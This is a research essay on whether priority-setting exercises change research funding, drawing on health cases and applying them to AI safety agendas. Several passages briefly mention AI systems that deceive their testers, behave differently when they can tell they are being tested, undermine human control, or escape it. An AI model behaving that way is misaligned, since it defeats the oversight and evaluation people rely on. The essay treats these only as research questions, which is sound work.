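A priority-setting exercise can be fair and fully reported without affecting which studies get funded. Its effect is the difference between what funders support after the list is published and what they would have supported anyway. Nobody can observe what they would have supported, so an evaluation needs to compare funding for the listed questions with funding for similar questions that the panel considered but left off.

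effect on funding = change in the share of listed questions funded − change in the share of similar unlisted questions funded

Suppose funders supported 6 of 20 listed questions in the two years before publication and 11 in the two years after, while the number they supported among 20 narrowly excluded questions rose from 5 to 8. About three of the five extra listed questions would probably have been funded without the list. The list's effect is the 25-point rise among listed questions minus the 15-point rise among excluded ones, which is 10 percentage points, or two questions.

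If a topic gets funded after appearing on a priority list, that by itself is weak evidence that the list made a difference, because panels tend to choose topics that already interest many researchers and would attract grants anyway. A growing budget also raises the number of funded studies on every topic. If the priorities are broad, almost any study will match one of them.

Few organisers have prepared to test whether their exercise changes what gets funded. In *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries?* (2014), McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor reviewed 91 health exercises concerned with these countries and found no evidence of a strategy for implementation or follow-up in 78% of them. Some organisers may have approached funders later without writing about it, so the figure is a better measure of published plans than of effort. All the exercises involved researchers,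 but only 15 involved donors.

Funders' records seldom show whether priority setting changes what gets funded. According to *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care*, large funders in the UK, Canada and the US do not appear to report how much of their funding addresses priorities identified by patients.

### Counting trials and grants

The most informative comparison comes from Iran, where the health ministry and 40 medical universities drew up national research priorities for 2009 to 2013. *Iran's research prioritization* (Fakhri, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) examines how many trials in the national register matched these priorities before and during that period.

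| Field | Trials begun in 2004–2008 that matched a priority | Trials begun in 2009–2013 that matched a priority |
|---|---|---|
| Communicable diseases | 40 of 64 (63%) | 137 of 243 (56%) |
| Non-communicable diseases | 211 of 648 (33%) | 1,322 of 4,024 (33%) |

The number of non-communicable disease trials matching the priorities rose more than sixfold, but trials on other non-communicable diseases grew just as fast, so the priorities' share did not change. A rough 95% interval for the change in this share runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 4. For communicable diseases, the interval is much wider, from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 7.

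Someone could easily pick a success story from the results for single topics. The share of communicable disease trials that dealt with antimicrobial resistance rose from 3% to 13%, and the share on hospital infections rose from 9% to 23%. But the share on leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sandflies that was also on the list, fell from 19% to 3%.

The comparison has weaknesses that could hide an effect. The register opened only in 2008, so the earlier trials in it may be unrepresentative. The ministry published the final list in 2010, a year into the period the list covered, and researchers need time to plan a trial. Priorities such as "cancer" are too broad to show whether researchers turned to more useful questions within a field.

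A British study has a suitable comparison group but no baseline. In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) matched 452 studies with the 23 questions that reached a partnership's final workshop. Thirty funders awarded these studies nearly £113 million between January 2020 and July 2025. The table, calculated from the published counts, compares the top ten questions with the 13 that narrowly missed the list.

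| | Top ten | Other 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one matching study | 9 (90%) | 9 (69%) |
| Median number of studies with the question as a main aim | 6.5 | 2 |
| Highest number of studies with the question as a main aim | 289 | 15 |

The top ten had better coverage, but this is weak evidence that the list had an effect. If a question's place on the list had no effect on its funding, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about a quarter of the time. The period also begins when the partnership was only starting to collect questions, so some of the funding cannot be a response to the list.

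The questions also differ greatly in breadth. The first is about finding more effective and kinder treatments, which covers most of what cancer laboratories do, and 365 studies had it as a main or secondary aim. Every one of the 452 studies matched at least one of the 23 questions, so a match is weak evidence that anyone followed the list. The questions that went unfunded are more informative. Children's own first choice, a better experience in hospital, came sixth in the final list and received no funding.

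Tatum's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* covers many more partnerships. Of 525 James Lind Alliance priorities, 17% had led to research that was under way or complete, and the figure was 45% when steps towards a study were also counted. The paper doesn't compare these priorities with unlisted questions, so it can't show whether the lists made a difference. The lists may have more than tripled a question's chances if funders supported only 5% of similar unlisted questions, but they had no effect if funders supported 17% of those too.

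Tatum also found that higher-ranked priorities were more likely to receive funding. Funders may have started at the top of the lists, or the top-ranked questions may have been the ones that more people already wanted to study.

### Awareness and money after CHNRI exercises

Yoshida instead asked researchers whether a list had influenced them. Yoshida's thesis covers four CHNRI exercises on child deaths, published between 2009 and 2011. Yoshida searched for later papers on each exercise's top five priorities and contacted the researchers who wrote 120 of them, leaving out 11 papers written or co-written by exercise participants.

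Of the 57 who replied, nine said the exercise had influenced their choice of topic. Another five knew of it but said it had no influence, and the remaining 43 had not heard of it when they conceived their studies. Those nine are 16% of the people who replied, but would be 7.5% of everyone contacted if none of the people who didn't reply were influenced.

The survey gives little support to the claim in Rudan's history that WHO's child health exercises "directed global funding". But it could miss indirect influence. A foundation might base a call for proposals on a priority list, and applicants might never learn where the topics came from.

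The best evidence for a real effect comes from the exercise on newborn health. Funders later gave WHO more than $20 million for studies on six of the top ten priorities. Three of the six concerned kangaroo mother care, in which a parent holds a small baby skin to skin for long periods. Two members of the exercise's management team were donors. The Gates Foundation held two meetings on this part of the list, and WHO ran a workshop where researchers wrote proposals with interested donors present.

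According to Yoshida, the foundation already favoured this kind of care, so it might have funded some of the work anyway. The list could still have affected which studies it chose and how soon they began. Yoshida also helped to run an exercise on midwifery, which led to a research alliance and several international meetings with donors. Its priorities had received no funding by the time of the 2019 thesis. The two cases suggest that meetings with donors are not enough to secure funding.

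### Why some lists get further than others

Interviews can help explain these differences. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships. Thirteen had led a partnership, and the others included patients, researchers who had used a partnership's list of priorities, and a manager at a public funder. The team chose interviewees for variety, partly with advice from the Alliance, so the interviews can show how a list might influence funding but not how often it does.

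In their interviews, Staley and colleagues heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority, or dropped a topic because it was missing from a list. Researchers mainly used a top ten to strengthen applications for studies they already had in mind. Staley and Crowe (2019) warn in *More than a Top 10*, a fuller report on the same interviews, that both funders and researchers may use priorities to legitimise existing plans. Some researchers said that a list gave them the confidence to keep applying. This would be a real effect if they would otherwise have given up, but counting the grants that match a list could not distinguish it from researchers relabelling existing plans as priorities.

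Inviting funders to steering group meetings or workshops at best started a relationship, and was not enough to influence their decisions. Partnerships made more progress when they worked closely with funders after the list of priorities was finished. A charity that both ran a partnership and funded research could influence funding most simply, by building the list into its own strategy. One such charity presented its top ten to its trustees, who then expected staff to report on progress against it. Even so, none of the charities in the study had decided to fund only listed priorities.

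A funder can also write a call for proposals around a list. Parkinson's UK joined Marie Curie and other charities in a call on incontinence, a problem that appeared in several top tens. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) has a standing call for James Lind Alliance priorities, advertised in Health and Care Research Wales' *2025/331 NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity*. Such calls matter because researchers otherwise choose the topics. Crowe and colleagues cite an analysis of British trials funded between 1980 and 2002, which found that researchers themselves had proposed most of the trials supported by the Medical Research Council and medical charities.

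A funding call leaves a clear record of how a priority list led to a grant, but calls can fail. One funder wrote a call without consulting the partnership, and the wording was so poor that nobody could write a suitable proposal. Other calls drew few applications because researchers lacked the skills or the interest. Some charities responded by bringing researchers together to do the groundwork first.

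Tatum found that research priorities were more likely to be funded if they named the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. But Yoshida observed that scorers in CHNRI exercises tended to give very specific questions lower scores than similar, less specific ones, perhaps because few people share such a narrow interest. Broad wording may therefore help a question onto a list but make it harder to fund. Organisers could rank broader questions first, then work with users and researchers to turn the top-ranked ones into specific studies.

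This second stage needs users because specialists can misread a priority. A partnership on young people's mental health asked how parenting styles affect treatment results. Funders confused this with the more familiar question of how parents' mental illness affects their children. In another case, NIHR asked for a survey of how the health service manages continence problems in disabled children. Parents pointed out that this would miss what families do for themselves, and the successful application included the families' own methods.

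Follow-up needs someone with time to do it. Steering groups sometimes felt exhausted by the end and had run out of funding. A partnership on cellulitis, a skin infection, lost momentum because no charity existed for the condition. The same person had led the partnership on eczema, which had a patient society to keep pressing for research. Organisers can avoid some of this by budgeting at the start for someone to do the follow-up. The evidence does not show how much this would achieve, since stronger organisations can both pay for follow-up and raise research money in other ways.

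Partnerships can have effects that counting grants would miss. The tinnitus partnership revealed that no clinical guidance existed for children with the condition, and its members helped bring together a group to write some. Clinicians also said that taking part had changed how they treated patients. These benefits may justify a partnership, but they do not show that its list of priorities redirected research.

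### What funders wanted in 2009

WHO tried to find out in advance which priorities funders would support. In March 2009, it invited 40 representatives of organisations that fund child health research to a meeting in Geneva, and 16 agreed to take part anonymously. They considered 50 priorities from five CHNRI exercises, the top ten for each of five major causes of child death.

The representatives ranked each list of ten by how likely their organisation was to fund the research. They also divided a notional $100 among the ten. The average allocation per priority ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, compared with $10 for an even split, even though researchers had placed all of these ideas near the top.

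Four priorities stood out as especially attractive to funders:

- how well community health workers recognise and treat acute respiratory infections
- what stops people from using oral rehydration, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea
- how to promote breastfeeding, handwashing and other care at home
- whether routine home visits to newborns are feasible and effective.

The discussion that followed helped explain the differences. Researchers tended to favour the standard CHNRI criteria. Funders also cared about novelty, value for money, how clear and specific an idea was, and whether the research group could compete internationally, and they wanted new projects to complement their earlier investments. Ministries and international organisations were more concerned with local research capacity and affordable treatments, while industrial funders might look for patents.

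The amounts were hypothetical, and the representatives did not speak officially for their organisations or commit any money. The meeting therefore measured stated preferences, which could differ from later grants.

It also raised the question of whether to add attractiveness to funders as a scoring criterion. This would probably increase the share of priorities that later receive money, but partly because the panel would be predicting funders' choices instead of changing them. The criterion would also penalise neglected questions, which a list has most reason to promote. Organisers could instead publish funders' ratings beside the priority scores. A question with a high priority score and a low funder rating would be a good candidate for follow-up.

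### Where influence on AI safety funding could be shown

The same problems arise in judging whether a government or foundation has acted on a list of AI safety priorities. A call for proposals that cites the list is useful evidence, but the funder might have chosen the topic anyway.

| Evidence | What it would suggest | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A call cites the list | The funder's staff knew of the list | They chose the topics first and added the citation later |
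| A call uses the list's distinctive wording | The staff drew on the list when writing the call | The same experts advised on both |
| A funder enters a listed area for the first time | The list may have changed its plans | A new model or a serious incident made the area urgent |
| Dated internal plans change after staff read the list | The list probably affected the decision | The staff learned something else at the same time |

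Open Philanthropy was already active in the four areas that O'Brien and colleagues discuss in detail in the IAPS survey, so another grant from it in one of these areas would be poor evidence that the survey influenced its funding. A first grant in a highly ranked area it had previously ignored would be better evidence, especially if its staff could show when they decided to make it.

The Singapore Consensus's influence on funding is harder to isolate. Government bodies helped produce it, so a government programme that matches the text might reflect what officials wanted before drafting began. Funders also saw the events that shaped the 2026 edition's three critical priorities and could have reached the same conclusions on their own. That edition was published in July 2026, too recently for many grants to have moved from a call for proposals to an award.

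The AI security agenda by Gekker and colleagues is a better starting point because its counts of existing efforts give a rough baseline and its projects are narrower than whole research fields. Someone could repeat the count in 2027 to see whether projects in the two top-ten lists had gained more new efforts than projects with slightly lower scores.

### When a few funders hold most of the money

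Priorities could be easier to get funded in a field with a few large funders. If one foundation provides half of the field's grants, persuading a handful of its staff could redirect more money than persuading dozens of small charities. The organisers could find out what these staff need to know before designing the priority-setting exercise, and the foundation could turn a priority into a call for proposals within weeks.

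The exercise could also be redundant. A large funder may already consult the same experts, read the same papers and know about unpublished projects. If its staff would have chosen the same topics anyway, a survey would take up respondents' time without changing what it funds. Smaller donors and new government programmes may have no specialists of their own, so they could gain more from the resulting list of priorities.

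Organisers can test with little effort whether a priority-setting exercise changes funding, by asking the main funders to write down how they expect to divide next year's money before they see the results. If a funder's plan already matches the list of priorities, the funder learns little from the exercise, although the results may reassure others that its choices have wider support. If the plan differs from the list and the funder keeps it, the funder should be able to give a reason. Only a change of plan after reading the list would suggest that the funder had used it.

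A field with few major funders is also harder to study statistically. If one foundation changes its strategy, funding for ten questions could rise together. Those increases would all come from one decision, so they would not be ten separate pieces of evidence that priority lists work.

### A feasible evaluation

An AI safety exercise could measure its own effect at modest cost if the organisers prepare before publication. They should:

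1. Register the full ranking, the cut-off and the rules for matching a grant to a question.
2. Record every relevant grant they can find from the previous two years, including its date and amount.
3. Choose the questions just above and just below the cut-off as the main comparison.
4. Publicise only the questions above the cut-off, and release the full ranking when the follow-up ends.
5. Count new grants after 12 and 24 months, using people who do not know which questions made the list.
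6. Ask funders and grantees when they planned each project and whether the list changed anything.

The comparison works best close to the cut-off, because expert rankings are unstable and chance partly decides which questions fall on either side. That instability is usually a weakness, but it helps here because a later funding gap between two questions with almost the same score is less likely to come from a difference in merit.

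Holding back the full ranking conflicts with the case for publicity, so the organisers should announce the delay and the reason for it. If they publish everything at once, they can still compare the questions they promoted with those they only listed, but the contrast will be weaker because funders can read about both.

The matching rules should count only a grant's main aim, because the childhood cancer study shows how easily almost any grant can be matched to a broad question. The evaluators should report how many questions receive any funding as well as the total amount, because, as Staley and colleagues point out, some questions need only a small study while others need an expensive trial.

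If a funder with a fixed budget moves one grant from an excluded question to a listed one, the excluded group loses a grant and the listed group gains one, so the difference between them grows by two. The list has changed the funder's choice but has not increased total spending. Evaluators should therefore publish the change in each group alongside the difference.

A single top-ten list has too few questions to test reliably whether listing a question affects its funding. Suppose funders would support 17% of unlisted questions, the rate Tatum found for listed ones, and listing doubled that rate to 34%. An evaluation would need about 100 listed and 100 unlisted questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, even if funders decided on each question independently. With 20 in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 56% or more.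 Several exercises would have to use the same matching rules and pool their results.

Randomisation would give stronger evidence. The organisers could take 40 questions with similar scores and randomly choose 20 for extra help, such as a draft call for proposals and a person paid to approach funders. They could still publish all 40, so they would not have to withhold any priorities. This would test whether follow-up affects funding, which is easier to act on than a finding about lists in general. If the supported questions attracted no more funding than the others, the organisers could spend the money for extra help on research instead.

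## Where the comparison with AI safety fails

The older methods depend on conditions that health research usually meets. Health researchers share a measure of disease burden, can learn from past patients, and can usually test an approved drug without its maker's help. AI safety meets these conditions only partly, so some steps of these methods may not work there.

### No common measure of harm

Health researchers often measure disease burden in disability-adjusted life years, which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they spend in poor health. A CHNRI panel can then judge whether a research idea would remove 5% or 15% of the total burden of pneumonia. AI has no comparable total, because its possible harms range from fraud and discrimination to mass deaths and the collapse of democracy. The CHNRI criterion on burden reduction therefore cannot work in its original form.

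O'Brien and colleagues instead used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. A threshold is easy to understand, but it treats an accident that kills 101 people the same as a pandemic that kills millions. The invented figures below show how much two areas of research might reduce the chance of at least one disaster above each threshold, in percentage points.

| Threshold | Making AI reliable in hospitals | Stopping AI from helping to build biological weapons |
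|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 20 | 2 |
| More than 100 deaths | 6 | 2 |
| More than 10,000 deaths | 0 | 1.5 |
| More than 1 million deaths | 0 | 1 |

The hospital research looks three times as valuable at the survey's threshold, but only the weapons research has any value if the threshold is raised to 10,000 deaths. Nobody has repeated the survey with another threshold, so we don't know how much its actual ranking would change.

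The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues shows that the choice of measure can affect which risk comes first. Dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. But the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. A funder worried mainly about the worst outcomes would put dangerous capabilities first, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

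The two studies also weigh money against lives very differently. O'Brien and colleagues pair 100 deaths with $10 billion, which implies a value of $100 million per death. Saeri and colleagues call harm catastrophic above 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, research that prevents financial losses would therefore count for far more relative to research that saves lives. They warn that their levels may not match across types of harm, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

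Some harms can't be measured well in deaths or dollars. The survey's 20 areas on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy all received too few ratings to be ranked. This may be partly because many respondents were machine-learning academics, but the threshold also gives people little reason to rate research on discrimination. Its wording also leaves unclear whether the deaths must come from one event, so respondents might disagree about whether to count, for example, 200 separate suicides to which chatbots contributed.

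Organisers can ask about importance at two or three thresholds, state whether separate deaths are added together, and publish a ranking for each threshold. Funders can then use the ranking that fits their aims, and an area that ranks high in all of them is a safer choice. Separate rankings make the choice of threshold visible, but they don't show how to weigh deaths against lost privacy or political freedom, so any overall ranking will still depend on someone's values.

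### Disasters without past cases

An expert judging whether a new vaccine would work can look at how earlier vaccines performed. There is no such record for preventing the outcomes that worry many AI safety researchers most, such as a system escaping human control and causing mass deaths. CHNRI panels would therefore lack the evidence they normally use to judge effectiveness, and an evidence and gap map would contain no studies that measured the outcome itself.

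Experts also disagree about how likely such disasters are. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's percentages as a summary of beliefs, not as real-world frequencies. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows only the uncertainty in the panel's average, so individual experts' estimates may have differed much more.

An average can make sharp disagreement look like indifference. In the IAPS survey, seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which traces a model's behaviour to specific parts of its internal workings. Their mean rating was 3.43, not far above the neutral 3. But only two sets of ratings fit both this mean and the published variance of 2.95, and neither includes a 3: 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5.

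Disagreement may also raise the ranking of research on measurement. O'Brien and colleagues report that the five areas with the strongest agreement all relate to evaluation, monitoring or detection, while people disagreed most about how to implement safety mechanisms. Someone who doubts that a disaster is likely can still support a test for it, but has less reason to support an expensive defence.

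One remedy is to ask about the risk and the research separately:

expected benefit = chance of the disaster × share of that chance the research would remove

Suppose two experts agree that a research programme would remove a tenth of the risk of losing control of AI, but one puts that risk at 20% and the other at 0.2%. The first would expect the programme to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, and the second by 0.02. A single importance rating would hide their agreement about the research. If they instead gave separate estimates of the risk and of the share the programme would remove, a funder could combine the second estimate with its own view of the risk. But a funder with no good estimate of the risk still couldn't tell from the ranking whether the programme deserves money.

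Researchers can also study warning signs. Casper and Mindermann treat AI behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning, and write that it is already a major challenge for safety testing. A panel can use evidence to judge whether a method detects this behaviour, but it has to rely on opinion to judge whether detecting it would prevent a disaster.

### Lists that go out of date

O'Brien and colleagues began consulting experts in late October 2024 and published their report in May 2025, by which time reasoning models had raised new problems. Their survey listed tests of whether AI can automate AI research, but too few respondents rated them to produce a ranking. By November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had examined automated research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was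 improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

Faster progress makes a list age faster:

age at the old pace = time since the survey × speed-up

At twice the pace, a 12-month-old list is as outdated as a 24-month-old list used to be. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, which would make the list's equivalent age 13 to 35 months. The estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. Safety questions may also change more slowly than scores on well-defined tasks.

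Health researchers had to set priorities in a fast-moving field during COVID-19. *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* (Polašek, Wazny and colleagues, 2022) describes a CHNRI exercise for low- and middle-income countries. It took about seven months from the protocol in September 2021 to publication in April 2022, as long as the IAPS survey. Of the 642 people invited, 79 proposed ideas and 52 scored the final 192 questions.

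The Omicron variant spread around the world during those months, but the list probably remained useful because its top question, about barriers to fair access to vaccination, did not depend on the variant. The bigger problem was that the work started about 18 months into the pandemic. Researchers published more than 220,000 papers on COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, many of them before anyone had scored a question.

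At least four other CHNRI exercises on COVID-19 covered narrower subjects, such as maternity services and vaccination in Europe. Narrow exercises would suit AI safety too, because organisers could repeat one on AI agents, for example, without setting priorities for the whole field again.

The Singapore Consensus is instead revised every year. The July 2026 edition came with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which companies had begun to deploy much more widely. Revision lets contributors keep what is still valid, but a problem that emerges in August may not be covered until the next edition, almost a year later.

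A continuously updated survey, which O'Brien and colleagues plan to explore, would shorten this delay if enough people kept answering. If ratings expired after six months and each of the 105 areas needed ten ratings, the organisers would need 1,050 ratings every six months, or 105 respondents rating ten areas each. At the IAPS survey's response rate, they would have to invite about 1,000 people each time. A shortlist of 20 areas would need only 20 respondents.

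Changes in who responds would also affect the results. An area's score might rise in March because more of its supporters answered that month. The organisers should therefore ask some people to rate the same areas repeatedly, and report how much their ratings change. They could also add a round after a major model release. A live survey could probably keep a shortlist current this way, but covering the whole field would be difficult without paying respondents.

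### Questions that outsiders cannot study

In AI safety, a few companies control many of the models, computing power and internal records that researchers need. This can make CHNRI answerability scores misleading. If half the panel works inside these companies and scores an idea 1, while the outsiders score it 0, the idea gets 50%. A funder could then take it to be moderately difficult, when only researchers inside the companies can do it.

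Organisers should label each question with the access it requires, as in these examples:

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Do the safeguards on a downloadable model survive retraining? | The public model and enough computing power |
| Does a new model behave differently when it can tell that it is in a test? | The model before release, and perhaps its internal workings |
| Do a company's AI overseers catch mistakes by its other AI systems? | Internal records and staff |

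Some of these barriers are easier to lower than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments encourage companies to waive fees for poorly funded researchers and to let outsiders study models before release. Researchers can also work on open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones by months, so relying on them may delay an answer but not prevent it.

Neither solution helps much with questions about what happens inside a company. Casper and Mindermann want research on how to verify oversight that developers have delegated to AI systems, but outsiders cannot normally observe this oversight. Negotiated access can help, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. According to Lorica, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR could publish its main conclusions, which would otherwise have been unavailable to the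 public. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public cannot fully check those conclusions.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

AI safety research can do harm if it helps developers build more capable systems before adequate safeguards exist. Health priority setting has no standard way to score such harm. Polašek and colleagues used five criteria, none of which measures whether the research could make things worse. CHNRI answers run from 0 to 1, so a harmful idea cannot score lower than a useless one.

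One IAPS respondent raised this concern about the survey's top-ranked area, forecasting new capabilities. A good forecast could give regulators warning of a dangerous ability, but it could also help a developer decide which larger models are worth building. A risk assessment can also contain information useful to competitors. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

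Organisers could add a criterion on capability gains, but if the scores were averaged, high scores on the other criteria could hide a bad score on this one. A separate warning would work better. For example, if a third of the scorers expected a project to speed up AI development substantially, a small group could review it and recommend conditions on publication.

Some dangerous experiments in health research go through similar reviews, separate from priority-setting. In 2014, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

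A review can catch an obvious problem, but reviewers may disagree about how much acceleration in AI development a safety gain would justify. They would also have to guess whether a company would soon make the same discovery anyway. The IAPS respondent suggested helping independent researchers and academic laboratories work with the newest models, but developers could still use whatever those researchers published.

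### AI systems as research labour

A tractability rating depends on how much work a project needs, and AI is changing this unevenly. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science* that the scientists they surveyed save nearly seven hours a week by using AI. As computational work gets faster, physical experiments and checking results increasingly hold projects up.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall gives more detail on the same survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. The scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

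The effect on a project depends on how much of the work AI can speed up:

new duration = old duration × (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster it makes that share. The table applies the formula to two invented projects, with k = 10.

| Project | Share AI speeds up | Old duration | New duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a tool to search models' internal workings | 80% | 30 months | 8.4 months |
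| Studying how hospital staff notice AI errors | 30% | 20 months | 14.6 months |

Before the speed-up, only the hospital study would fit within the IAPS survey's two-year period. Afterwards, both projects fit and the tool takes less time. A funder using the old ratings could wrongly reject the tool.

Researchers disagree about what caused the speed-up at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace may require AI to multiply researchers' labour about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, and calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain.

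Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and this also speeds up progress. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

In a model of work on AI capabilities, a tenfold increase in labour alone would make progress about 3.5 times faster, while a tenfold increase in both labour and computing power would make it ten times faster. Safety research may be similar. If so, outside teams that can afford AI assistants but not large experiments will gain much less than company teams. A tractability question should therefore specify an amount of computing power as well as a sum of money.

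Fields also differ in how hard their results are to check. Hall points out that people can check a mathematical proof against formal rules but have to test a predicted protein function in a laboratory. Formal verification, which uses proofs to show that an AI system meets a specification, ranked only 54th in the IAPS survey, with a mean tractability of 3.09. It may be more tractable now that AI systems can produce advanced proofs, though a proof is useful only if its assumptions match the real system. Research on hidden aims has no check as reliable as a formal proof.

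AI may also narrow the range of ideas that people submit. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI to propose what to investigate. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a shift towards safer questions. Organisers could ask people to submit at least one idea before they consult a model.

Organisers could keep tractability ratings current by collecting new ones just before a funder opens a call, from people who have tried the latest tools on similar work. They should also ask these raters how long checking the results would take. This would work well for short projects, but for a two-year grant the raters would still have to guess what AI will be able to do in the second year. If ideas keep accumulating faster than anyone can test them, it will become more important to rank them by the experiments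 and checking time they need.

### Similar problems in health and conservation

Health and conservation arguably face novelty, commercial control and deep disagreement too, yet they still set priorities. COVID-19 was a new disease, and conservation scans regularly cover technologies with no track record. But when COVID-19 appeared, researchers already knew how to run vaccine trials and study why people refuse vaccines, and six of the top 15 questions in the exercise by Polašek and colleagues were about vaccination. AI safety researchers have less established knowledge to apply to a system that can deceive its testers.

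Commercial control is a closer parallel, because drug companies also control their experimental products and have held back disappointing trial results. Medicine has reduced this problem with public trial registers and regulators who can demand data before approving a drug. AI safety researchers therefore lack access partly because the rules are weak, and governments could change those rules. Until they do, outsiders will find it harder to study an unreleased model than an approved drug.

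Health experts also disagree about priorities. In the newborn-health exercise, scorers from richer and poorer countries shared only eight of their top 20 ideas. But most of these ideas concerned problems that already affect many babies, and trials can show which treatments work. In contrast, people who disagree about whether AI will escape human control may not get decisive evidence until it is too late to act.

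A better comparison from conservation is the proposal to cool the planet with reflective particles, which nobody has tried on a large scale. The 12 organisations that assessed it did not have to agree on how likely it was. Each organisation named an event that would make it reconsider, and AI safety funders who disagree about the chance of a disaster could do the same.
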